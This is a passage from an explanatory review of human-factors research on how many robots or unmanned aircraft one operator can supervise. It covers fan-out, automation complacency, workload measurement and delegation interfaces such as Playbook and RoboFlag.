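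In the busier session, the active version produced significantly longer queues than the superactive version, even though it was designed to prevent queues by helping people spread out their work. Its users became absorbed in fixing the predicted busy periods and kept asking to delay attacks, although following one recommendation sometimes created a new conflict. Meanwhile, they missed aircraft that needed immediate attention. According to Cummings and Mitchell, these users were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

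Each group had three people, so one unusually good or bad operator could change the ranking of the four software versions, and the researchers warn against generalising. Delay from lost awareness, the largest kind, did not differ significantly across the versions overall.

They recorded lost awareness when an aircraft needed attention and the operator was not engaged in any task, which they determined from mouse clicks and the computer's record of events. An operator who was working out what to do before touching the mouse could therefore count as unaware of the problem, so some of the 263.7 seconds may have been thinking time.

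### The missile experiment

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) varied the number of systems directly by asking 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. The participants also had other tasks of varying difficulty. According to Cummings, the simulation was based on the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile and had two screens, one of which showed a map of all the missiles and targets.

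With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness also declined. A later review, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), summarises the result as a capacity of up to 12 missiles. Nobody supervised 13, 14 or 15, so the experiment can't show where between 12 and 16 performance began to fall.

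Cummings and Guerlain compared their result with studies of air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They also proposed a more general limit, that performance falls significantly when a person is busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

The queueing model makes this limit plausible. When the operator is busy 70 per cent of the time, a call that takes 20 seconds to handle waits about 47 seconds on average, and the wait grows rapidly as the workload rises. The rule allows her four robots like those in the first example. A fifth would keep her busy for 150 seconds in every 210, or 71 per cent of the time. Seven robots, the number the basic formula gives, would keep her busy all the time.

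An advantage of the rule is that it doesn't depend on the number of missiles or aircraft tested. However, the share of time an operator is busy is an imperfect measure of workload. The computer may record an operator as idle while they are checking a quiet system, and being busy 70 per cent of the time is much easier to manage when the work is spread over an hour than when it comes in bursts.

### Why the estimates range from two to twelve

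Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compare estimates for several kinds of unmanned vehicle. The operators in these studies had very different jobs.

| Vehicles | Estimated number | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance aircraft | 2, with reliable automation | Handled both navigation and the equipment on board |
| Combat aircraft, with the computer proposing plans | 4 in the final design, after tests with 4, 6 and 8 | Accepted or rejected plans, or submitted different ones |
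| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | 5 | Managed the mission with varying help from the computer |
| Munitions that search a wide area for targets | 8 | Set high-level goals |
| Tomahawk missiles | 12 | Redirected missiles in flight |

The review explains the differences by dividing control into layers. The innermost layer keeps the vehicle stable, the next one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and its equipment. A person who has to fly an aircraft by hand has little attention left for its route or its targets. The missile operators worked only on the mission because the missiles stabilized and navigated themselves.

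The figure for the munitions was based on the assumption that they could find targets and choose among themselves which one should act, but no munitions in service could do this at the time. The review also reported that meaningful comparison was hard because the studies defined control differently and used different levels of automation.

The time a person spends interacting with one robot may grow with the number of robots they supervise. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to compare, and Olsen and Goodrich expect understanding to take more effort too.

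Suppose an interaction takes 20 seconds plus 3 seconds for each robot on the screen. A test with one robot would give an interaction time of 23 seconds. If the neglect time is 180 seconds, the formula would then give a limit of eight robots. But with eight robots, each interaction takes 44 seconds, so the operator would need more than five minutes to deal with the other seven. The most she could manage is five robots.

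Olsen and Wood found a small effect of this kind in a race where they varied the robots' speed. As the speed of the bounce robots rose, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and the calculated effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Crandall and colleagues partly allow for the problem by giving people arithmetic or a second robot to handle while measuring the first. This captures the effect of returning to a robot after doing something else, but not the effect of having to choose among eight robots.

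### Systems that affect one another

The basic formula assumes that the systems are identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent only if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The aircraft in the search for the missing boat do not meet this definition, so an interaction time measured on South alone would leave out the work that South's return created on West.

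Crandall and colleagues relax the assumption that the robots are identical. They call a mixed team feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the rest of the team. Suppose every interaction takes 30 seconds, and three robots can run alone for 180 seconds but a fourth for only 60. Dealing with the first three takes 90 seconds, which is longer than the fourth can run alone, so the team is not feasible.

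The operator could still manage by visiting the demanding robot twice in each round. She could help it, then two of the others, then help it again before the last one. The demanding robot would never be alone for more than 60 seconds, and the others never for more than 120. The test can reject a team that a sensible operator could handle because it assumes one visit per robot per round.

### Calls that arrive together

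Queueing models account for calls that cluster by chance, but they usually assume that one call doesn't make another more likely. That assumption is wrong in a squall, which can trigger several calls at once. If all seven robots in the first example call together, they wait an average of 90 seconds, although under the basic formula one person can supervise seven robots with no waiting.

Cummings and Mitchell's waiting time includes such delays only as an average. In the busier session with the active software, most of the queueing came from a few large queues late in the mission. An operator who copes for 25 minutes and fails in the last five could have the same average as one who is slightly late throughout, but the first is more likely to lose an aircraft.

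*Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) turns fan-out into a dynamic model of the operator's workload. This suits the problem better than a fixed maximum because an operator might be able to supervise more than four aircraft for most of a flight but fewer than four during a squall.

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) make a related criticism in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, a study of robots that play football. The usual model assumes that the operator turns to whichever robot has fallen below acceptable performance, and it ignores false alarms. A false alarm takes up the operator's time without improving any robot, while another robot may need her attention.

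### Who decides what is acceptable?

A robot's neglect time depends on the minimum level of performance that someone chooses to accept. In one experiment by Crandall and colleagues, robots that followed a series of waypoints were still performing at about 40 per cent of their capacity after 30 seconds without attention. Their neglect time is longer than 30 seconds if 30 per cent is acceptable and shorter if 50 per cent is required. A manager can therefore raise the estimate of how many robots one operator can supervise by accepting worse performance.

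A designer can also raise fan-out by making the robots slower. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so the operator can neglect it for longer. Olsen and Wood's bounce robots had a fan-out of 4.44 at speed 3 and 1.62 at speed 15. If we multiply the number of moving robots by their speed, the slow group covered about 55% as much distance as the fast group in the same time, even though it had nearly three times as many robots moving.

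Crandall and colleagues treat the threshold as a choice. They calculate how well each possible team would perform at different thresholds, then pick the best team that one person can manage. They suggest that other standards may suit some tasks, such as being 90 per cent confident that a robot won't fail. This method works well for a designer who knows what good performance is worth, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single number for how many robots a person can supervise.

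### Operators who change their methods

People also change how they work when they have too much to do. Crandall and colleagues used measurements from 13 people to predict how well 24 others would manage three robots in a simulated maze. Some robots needed instructions at each junction, while others planned their own routes. Predicted completion times were close to actual times in simple mazes. In complex ones, teams with two or three robots that needed instructions at each junction finished much faster than predicted.

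The operators had stopped looking after all three robots and ignored any that had no goal nearby. They spread the robots around the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them, a strategy the paper compares to a "zone defense" in sport. This worked because any robot could collect any goal. The operator of the four aircraft searching for the boat could not save work this way, because ignoring East would leave its sector unsearched.

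Crandall and colleagues reply that the model failed where it had already predicted that two robots would do as well as three, so it had at least identified the overload. It also ranked the teams in almost the right order. That ranking is enough for a designer choosing between two kinds of robot, but someone deciding how many aircraft to give an operator needs an accurate number. Later work, including *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, tries to predict how changes to the team or the design would affect overall performance.

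## What happens to a supervisor's attention and judgement as load rises?

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulated attack, the longest delays came when an aircraft needed help and the operator was not working on anything. To understand such delays, we need to know how people choose where to look and how much they rely on a machine to monitor for them.

### How often to look

An operator can study only one aircraft closely at a time, so she checks each of them at intervals. John Senders, an engineering psychologist, applied the sampling theorem of communications engineering to people watching instruments. To follow a signal completely, an observer has to read it at least twice in each cycle of its fastest fluctuation. A gauge whose fastest cycle takes 16 seconds needs a look every eight seconds, and one whose fastest cycle takes ten minutes needs a look every five minutes. By this rule, a gauge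 that fluctuates quickly takes up more of the observer's time than a steady one, even if the steady one matters more.

A supervisor usually needs to know only enough about a signal to act, not enough to reconstruct all of it. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out how long she should wait between looks if she resets the controls each time using the best information she has. Sheridan calculated the benefit of a look by averaging over every reading she might get, assuming she makes her best response to each.

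A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose an aircraft drifts at random from its planned track, so that the expected squared error grows by v every second after the operator last corrected it. Each look costs c, because it takes her away from something else. If she looks every T seconds, then:

Average cost per second = c / T + vT / 2

The cost is lowest when T = √(2c / v). With c = 50 and v = 1, she should look every ten seconds, at an average cost of 10. If the drift is four times as fast, she should look twice as often.

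In the experiment behind *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalised for each sample they took and for their squared errors. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways.

In the simple case, such departures do little harm. Looking every five seconds or every 20 raises the average penalty only from 10 to 12.5. They do much more harm when a small delay can lose an aircraft. If a fault destroys the aircraft unless the operator sees it within 12 seconds, an operator who looks every ten seconds catches every fault, but one who looks every 20 misses 40 per cent.

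### Which task to take next

An operator who is busy with one task may find another that needs several minutes of work. If she cannot do both at once, she has to decide whether to switch. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) presents a model of this decision based on the combined results of 31 experiments. According to the version in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016), people tend to switch to tasks that are important, interesting, easy and salient (hard to overlook). Once they have started, though, they are less likely to leave a hard task than an easy one.

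The table applies the idea to the search for the missing boat. The scores, from 1 to 3, are invented, and all four attributes count equally.

| Task | Priority | Interest | Salience | Ease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what North's orange shape is | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Turn South home before its battery runs low | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Look through East's latest pictures | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

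The operator goes to North, although South has higher priority. North's picture is hard to interpret, so she is likely to stay there.

Suppose South would take her 20 seconds and North two minutes. Dealing with South first would keep North waiting 20 seconds, whereas dealing with North first would keep South waiting two minutes. Her liking for easy tasks would have helped her here, since doing the shorter of two jobs first always reduces the average wait. Instead, her interest in the orange shape and the prominence of the alert led her to start with the longer job.

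Telling her that batteries come first may not help much. In an eye-tracking test of the model, Zabala found signs that priority affects how long people spend on a task rather than which task they choose. An operator who had learned the rule might give South more careful attention without getting to it any sooner. A flashing battery warning could work better. If it raised South's salience from 1 to 3, South's total would be 10 and she would go there first, though this would stop working once every aircraft had a flashing warning.

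### The cost of leaving a system

Whenever the operator returns to an aircraft, she has to rebuild her situation awareness before she can work on it. Suppose this takes 15 seconds, and two aircraft each need a minute of work. If she finishes one before starting the other, she needs 150 seconds. If she alternates, doing 20 seconds of work at a time, she needs 210. But alternating lets her first look at the second aircraft after 35 seconds instead of 75, which is worth the extra minute if she doesn't know how serious the second problem is.

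She may also forget what she was about to do. *Applied Attention Theory* describes a 1987 crash in Detroit that killed more than 100 people. A request from air traffic control interrupted the pilots as they prepared the aircraft for take-off. When they returned to their checklist, they skipped the step for setting the flaps, without which the wings could not produce enough lift. A person who resumes a list one line too late may see nothing to show that she missed a step. Supervising several systems involves many such interruptions, and the participants who left an aircraft circling because they forgot to arm and fire may have made the same mistake.

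The opposite failure is staying on one task too long. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2016), in *The role of time on task in multi-task management*, call this "cognitive tunneling" and attribute it to extreme resistance to switching. For example, users of Cummings and Mitchell's "active" software kept rearranging future attacks while other aircraft needed immediate attention.

Software that interrupts the operator can break her fixation on one aircraft, but each interruption is another chance for her to lose her place. A note of what she was doing, shown when she returns, would make losing her place less likely without making fixation more likely.

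### Deciding in a hurry

Load affects what people decide as well as where they look. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Mosier and others in which pilots under time pressure made faster but less accurate decisions. The pilots relied on the information that stood out most instead of using all that was available. Participants in the missile experiment took a similar shortcut, often redirecting a missile that was good enough rather than the best one.

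The missile operators may have been right to do so. They had 16 missiles to compare and a target that might move, so finding the best missile might not have been worth a few minutes' delay. The pilots' shortcut is harder to defend because their accuracy fell.

A computer's recommendation is often the most prominent information on the screen. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues review, Manzey and others gave participants an automated aid to help them diagnose faults while handling other tasks. The aid improved performance on both the diagnosis and the other tasks. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about half the participants followed it.

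### Missed failures

Some automation fails by giving no warning. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied this kind of failure with 40 people and a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already reported what appears to be the main part of the same work, with 24 people aged 19 to 43.

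In that experiment, each participant used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute period, a fault made a gauge's pointer drift from its normal position. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

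For some participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or nine. For the others, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions, and the computer stopped detecting faults altogether in the last two.

In the first block, people with a variable computer and people with a constant one did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught. In every later block, the variable group caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the computer stopped working, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

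Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that a person who repeatedly sees a device behave the same way forms a fixed view of it and stops examining it. They treat this as automation complacency, which is too little checking of automation that has usually been right.

The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports defines complacency as resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", so calling someone complacent requires a judgement about whether their assumption was justified. Checking a good automatic monitor less often can be as sensible as looking less often at a steady gauge, but this does not explain these results well. The people whose computer missed seven faults in every block had much more reason to check than those whose computer missed two, yet the two subgroups did not differ significantly. The variable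 group also detected more faults without any measurable loss in tracking or fuel management. However, with 24 people spread over several conditions, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

Complacency is hard to see while the automation works. Suppose a computer catches 87.5 per cent of faults, and one person catches 80 per cent of the faults it misses while another catches 30 per cent. The first person and the computer together catch 97.5 per cent of all faults, and the second person and the computer catch 91.3 per cent, which might look like a small difference in skill. If the computer fails completely and each person's detection rate stays the same, the first catches 80 per cent of all faults and the second 30 per cent.

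When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected the computer's misses very efficiently, whatever its reliability. Other tasks had therefore taken their attention away from the gauges. This matters most to people supervising several systems, because attending to each one leaves less attention for checking the others.

In a companion experiment in the 1992 report, researchers automated one task at a time and introduced small irregularities into it. People later reported half of the irregularities in the tracking task, 40 per cent in the gauge task and 25 per cent in fuel management, the most complex of the three. Some may have seen an irregularity and forgotten it before the researchers asked.

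### When an aid is worse than none

People who check an unreliable machine too little can do worse than they would without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold for diagnostic aids at about 75 per cent reliability, citing work that includes a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. People depend on an aid less as it becomes less reliable, but some still depend on it below the threshold, when they would do better to ignore it.

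The paper also gives the threshold as a sensitivity, d′, of 1.35. d′ measures how well a detector separates faults from normal readings, regardless of how readily it raises the alarm. If faults and normal readings are equally common and the detector is not biased towards either, the proportion it classifies correctly is Φ(d′ / 2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A d′ of 1.35 gives Φ(0.675), or 75% correct, so the two figures agree.

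Faults are usually much rarer than that. Suppose 20 readings in 1,000 are faulty, and an aid classifies 75 per cent of both the faulty and the normal readings correctly. It catches 15 faults and raises 245 false alarms, so only one alarm in 17 is real. The operator will probably start ignoring the alarms. The weaker computer in the gauge experiment caught only 56 per cent of faults, but the researchers report no false alarms, so its users could safely leave the flagged faults to it. A single reliability figure doesn't show this difference, and 75 per cent makes more sense as a warning sign than as a standard for approving an aid.

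An operator with several aids also has to remember how much to trust each one. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, distinguish between trust in each aid separately and trust in the system as a whole. Suppose North's software is right 95 per cent of the time and West's 70 per cent. An operator who treats both as about 82 per cent reliable will check North's software too much and West's too little.

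### The trade-off between routine work and failures

People argued for decades about whether automation helps its users or undermines them. A 2014 meta-analysis, the one Jamieson and Skraaning criticise, found evidence for both. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means a higher level or a later stage.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with their ranking on each outcome. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average tau across experiments. The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation made no difference.

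| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | Below 0.001 |
| Performance on that task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Performance on other tasks after the breakdown | 3 | 0 | |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
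| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation was clearly associated with better routine performance. It was also associated with worse performance when people suddenly had to take over, although only five of the nine experiments showed this. The evidence on workload and situation awareness is weaker. The p-value for workload was just above the usual 0.05 cut-off, even with a one-sided test for a change in the expected direction.

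The trade-off looked stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses or carries out an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people who must be ready to take over should keep some part in choosing actions. In the search, this would favour North's arrangement, where the operator approves each change of course, over West's, where she can only veto it. But the figure of −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, and the researchers identified the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions after seeing the data.

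A more basic limitation is that tau doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment in which people took one second longer to recover would get the same score as one in which they lost an aircraft, if the conditions came out in the same order and the differences were significant. The researchers used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. They also counted every difference that wasn't significant as a tie, so their analysis could miss real effects in small experiments.

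Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection of studies was reasonable, but they object that complex technology differs in kind from simple technology and behaves in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments on its parts. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from their findings. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the table's numbers to a control room. It is a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the results, because a designer has to decide how much to automate before there is a control room to study.

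In the gauge experiment, complacency disappeared when people had only one task, but in the meta-analysis the number of tasks made no apparent difference to the trade-off. Only four of the 18 pooled experiments used a single task, too few to settle the matter. The experiments also measured different things. Noticing that automation has missed a fault depends on looking, but taking over after a breakdown also takes skill and knowledge of the current state. The companion experiment of 1992 found no lasting harm to performance when people resumed a task after ten minutes of automation, but they knew when they would have to take over.

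Manzey and others had recommended medium levels of automation where people need to keep their manual skills. The meta-analysis found no safe medium level, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk when the automation failed. A designer therefore has to weigh how often failures happen and how serious their consequences are.

A person who supervises more systems will face failures more often. If each system fails independently in one shift out of 100, a person supervising one system will face a failure about that often. A person supervising ten will face at least one failure in nearly one shift out of ten.

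### Too little to do

A supervisor with very little to do may still be poorly prepared for an emergency. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites work by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy showing that fully automating a task creates an additional monitoring task, which people do poorly over long periods. Taken to the extreme, automation leaves an operator with several displays to watch and nothing else to do.

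The people who watched only the gauges did well, which seems to contradict this, but their sessions lasted half an hour. If faults came as often as in the version with three tasks, the computer left them between two and seven faults to find every ten minutes. A remote operator might wait weeks for a failure, and the experiment doesn't show how well she would watch a quiet system at the end of a long night shift.

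People also find other things to do. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews studies of adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance while the driver steers, and highly automated driving, which also steers. With either system, drivers who did something else at the same time had worse situation awareness than people driving manually. According to the review, only highly automated driving really lets the driver turn to other tasks. A supervisor with several systems is in a similar position, except that the other tasks are part of her job.

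Operators may monitor poorly because they are bored, which is the usual explanation, or because constantly watching for something that rarely happens exhausts them. The remedy depends on the cause, since a bored operator might benefit from supervising another aircraft, while a tired one needs a break.

Earlier findings on how partial automation affects drivers' workload are mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). In some studies, partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, and in others their workload was similar to that of manual driving.

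### Measuring workload

Part of the difficulty is that workload has no single measure. Researchers use three main kinds:

- **Ratings:** people score their own effort, time pressure and mental demand, often on a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index.
- **Secondary tasks:** people do something extra, such as arithmetic, and their performance on it indicates how much capacity the main task leaves over.
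- **Physiology:** instruments record signs such as heart rate and blinking.

Zhang (2017), in *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, measured workload with both ratings and physiological measures. Each of 48 participants controlled a simulated drone through an ordinary screen, an improved one or a deliberately worse one. The improved screen produced the lowest workload, and workload rose less with it than with the other screens when Zhang sped up the drone to make the task harder. Zhang recorded heart rate, heart rate variability and blink length, and singles out blink length as the measure that responded to the screen's design. Blink length was also related to how much participants knew about the drone's current state.

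Different measures of workload often give conflicting results about the effect of automation. In the 12 experiments in the meta-analysis that collected ratings, people reported less workload with more automation in six, no difference in four and more workload in two. Performance on secondary tasks improved in three of eight experiments and did not change in the other five. People may rate their workload just as high because monitoring the automation replaces the work it took away, or because they spend the time it frees on other tasks. In the second case, output could rise a lot while the rating stays the same.

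The timing of the measurement also matters when requests arrive in bursts. Suppose the operator has a quiet 25 minutes, then five minutes in which a squall sets off every battery warning at once. If she rates the whole half hour, she may well choose a moderate score. A heart monitor could show exactly when her heart rate rose, but not whether it rose because she had too much to do or because she had just lost an aircraft.

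## Does delegating whole tasks improve performance?

When a squall sets off every battery warning at once, an operator who instructs her aircraft one by one may fall behind before she reaches the last. She would save time if one instruction could cover several aircraft or a longer stretch of work. People who manage other people often delegate this way. For example, a rescue coordinator can ask an experienced pilot to check an island without dictating every turn.

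Christopher Miller, who designs control interfaces, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed that people should delegate to automation as they would to a trained subordinate. Miller sets out the requirements in *Delegation Architectures*. The supervisor keeps responsibility for the outcome and the authority that goes with it. She can give detailed instructions or leave the details to the subordinate, who must know the work well enough to supply them. She must also know what the subordinate can't do, and the two need a shared language for tasks and goals. Every delegated task leaves the subordinate some room to decide, and leaving more room saves the supervisor more work.

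### One mission in five forms

Suppose the crew of the missing boat may have reached a small island with four beaches, and the operator wants West to look for them there. Miller distinguishes five methods of delegation, each giving the subordinate a different duty.

| Method | The operator's instruction to West | What West's software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get clear pictures of all four beaches by four o'clock." | Achieve this by any available means, or report that it can't |
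| Plan | "Fly to the island, circle it once at 300 metres with the camera running, and return to your sector." | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Prohibition | "Don't fly over the seabird colony on the north cliff." | Avoid this, or report that it can't |
| Requirement | "Photograph the east beach before the others." | Include this in whatever it does, or report that it can't |
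| Priorities | "Each beach you photograph is worth 10 points, and each minute away from your sector costs 1." | Look for the course of action with the highest score |

An aircraft given a goal can fly differently from one given a plan. If low cloud covers the south beach, the aircraft with the goal has to descend below the cloud or try again later, while the one with the plan can circle once, photograph the cloud and go back to its sector. The operator could also give a partial plan that specifies the circuit of the island and leaves the route there to the software.

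A prohibition is useless without a goal, because West could obey it by staying where it is, but it can also make the goal impossible. If West must not fly over the seabird colony but can see the north beach only from there, it has to report back, which adds another request to the operator's queue.

Priorities let the software settle such conflicts itself. Suppose the round trip takes 12 minutes and each beach adds three. Photographing all four scores 40 − 24 = 16 points. If cloud raises the time for the south beach to 14 minutes, all four beaches score 40 − 35 = 5 and the other three score 30 − 21 = 9, so West skips the south beach without the operator's input. But if cloud completely hides three of the beaches, a trip to the fourth scores 10 − 15 = −5. West then won't go, even though the crew might be on that beach, and the operator may not have realised that her priorities would have this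 effect.

Miller recommends that a supervisor give instructions as priorities when she has to give them well in advance and can't list everything that might happen. One of his systems used priorities to allocate battlefield communications capacity according to the commander's intentions.

### From a called play to a set of assignments

Miller's best-known interface, Playbook, takes its name from team sports. A quarterback can call a play without telling each player what to do, because the team has already learned it. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) wanted to let one person direct several combat aircraft this way. At the time, each unmanned aircraft over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers.

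The person and the software share a task model, which breaks each play into smaller tasks and records their order and which are optional. In the 2002 example, a ground attack must include flying in, attacking and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's defences, for which the model has three methods. An automated planner uses the model to turn a short command into a complete plan.

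*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a simple play called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft flies to a place and takes pictures. The table shows how the play might work for the island.

| Stage | What the software does | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| She calls the play and marks the island on a map | Finds the tasks the play requires | Add optional tasks or specify how to do the required ones |
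| Choosing an aircraft | Picks West, which is nearby and has plenty of battery | Pick another aircraft |
| Planning the route | Works out a series of waypoints, the points the aircraft will pass through | Move waypoints or require a particular altitude |
| Checking the plan | Reports if West can't complete it, for example because the battery is too low | Approve the plan, relax a requirement or cancel |
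| Flying | Makes small adjustments and passes commands to the autopilot | Take back part of the task, down to setting each waypoint herself |

The user can stop specifying details at any point and leave the rest to the planner. In an early Playbook for planning combat missions, the user could choose an attack on an airfield and then mark a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. With as few as five selections, the planner could produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

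That prototype accepted plans and requirements but not yet goals or prohibitions, and users couldn't create new top-level plays. It planned missions before take-off, which is easier than directing aircraft already in the air. For example, if the operator calls the same play for an aircraft that is circling nearby, the planner has to detect that it can leave out the take-off.

According to Miller's 2005 paper, a supervisor can delegate more by handing over a broader task, more vehicles or other resources, or more authority to act without asking. For authority, Miller replaces Sheridan's ten levels with seven. They still include management by consent and management by exception, and they add a level at which the software only comments on the supervisor's own plan.

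The level can vary within a play, so the operator might let West choose its own route but require approval before it leaves its search sector. This had not been explored much in the Playbook prototypes, where the planner could draw up any plan that met the user's requirements and then submitted it for approval before or during the mission.

### The RoboFlag experiments

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of Playbook with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, participants could send robots to waypoints by hand, call plays such as patrolling the border, or do both.

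In the first experiment, people could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend, and the delegation interface helped them succeed more often and finish the mission faster. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they rated their workload slightly higher. The benefit of having both apparently outweighed the extra work of choosing between them.

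The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa describes in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. They differed in how many robots a single command could cover and in the kinds of command available. A "superplay" was a group play, such as offence or defence, that combined several ordinary plays.

| Robots covered by one command | Interfaces |
|---|---|
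| One | Waypoints only; plays only |
| All | Waypoints only; superplays only |
| Any number the person chose | Waypoints only; plays only; superplays only; a free choice of all three |

The experimenters classified the four interfaces in the bottom row as flexible and the other four as restricted. People performed better with the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

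This result does not show that plays failed, since participants reported less workload when they could use plays or superplays than when they had only waypoints. With eight robots, the flexible interfaces lost their advantage over the restricted ones, but two of the restricted interfaces also offered plays or superplays. Three of the four flexible interfaces allowed only one kind of command, so the advantage with four robots may have come mostly from choosing how many robots to command at once.

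The researchers suspected that full flexibility had become too much work. This is plausible, because a person can form 15 different groups from four robots and 255 from eight. Even without considering every group, people take longer to choose when there are more robots to sort. However, the experiment can't isolate this cause, because the opposing team also grew from four robots to eight, which gave people more opponents to watch.

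Furukawa tested the explanation with a computer model of the operator's work. The model divided the work into recognising the situation, deciding what to do and carrying it out, and assigned a time and a mental load to each task. Furukawa ran it 1,000 times for each combination of interface and number of robots, simulating 60 seconds of play each time. Simulated workload was higher with eight robots and generally higher with waypoints alone. It was also high when the operator could choose commands freely, especially with eight robots.

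These patterns resembled the participants' ratings, but Furukawa had built much of the explanation into the model by assuming that decisions take longer when there are more options and, in most conditions, that people are twice as likely to have to intervene by hand with eight robots as with four. The model also gave much lower workload than participants had reported for the two interfaces that commanded all the robots together. The match improved after Furukawa raised the chance of intervention for those interfaces. The simulation therefore shows that the burden of choosing could account for the ratings, but not that it removed the advantage in the game.

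RoboFlag is fairly good evidence that people perform better when they can combine plays with direct control of a small team. It is weaker evidence about real operations, where a supervisor may have to choose plays under stress and for hours at a time. Miller, whose company was developing Playbook, was one of the experimenters, so independent replications would be especially useful.

### Managing robots singly or as a team

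*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) compares attending to each robot in turn, as the basic fan-out formula assumes, with giving a command to a group of robots that coordinate among themselves. The paper reports four experiments with a total of 80 people.

In one experiment, 11 people each managed three simulated robots that had to tag three opponents in a maze. Two robots had to be close to an opponent at the same time to tag it. At random intervals, the person had to play Tetris and could not see or command the robots while playing. There were five versions of the controls.

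| Version | Commands available | What the robots did without a command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steering by hand | Waited |
| 2 | Also wandering and following an opponent | Waited |
| 3 | Same as version 2 | Wandered, and followed any opponent they met |
| 4 | Also moving as a team | Waited, but followed any opponent they met while wandering |
| 5 | Same as version 4 | Same as version 3 |

In versions 3 to 5, the robots could also free themselves when they got stuck.

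Goodrich and colleagues measured how often at least one robot was within sensor range of an opponent. Versions 3 and 5 did best, followed by 2 and 4, and steering by hand did worst. Version 4 added the team command to version 3 but also removed the automatic wandering, so the team command may not be why version 4 had fewer contacts. Its robots stopped when they finished a team move and did nothing until the person returned from Tetris.

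Very few people used the team command in version 4, and those who did were effective only while they were watching the robots. More people used it in version 5, where the robots went back to wandering or following after each move. Compared with version 3, which had the same automatic behaviours but no team command, version 5 produced fewer contacts while people were attending to the robots and many more while they were playing Tetris. People spent more of their attention on planning, and their plans kept working after they looked away.

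A team command is therefore much more useful if it also specifies what the robots do when they finish. If the operator sends three aircraft to the island together, she should decide beforehand whether they will then return to their sectors or circle until she has time for them. The study had only 11 participants, so it can't establish how large the benefit is.

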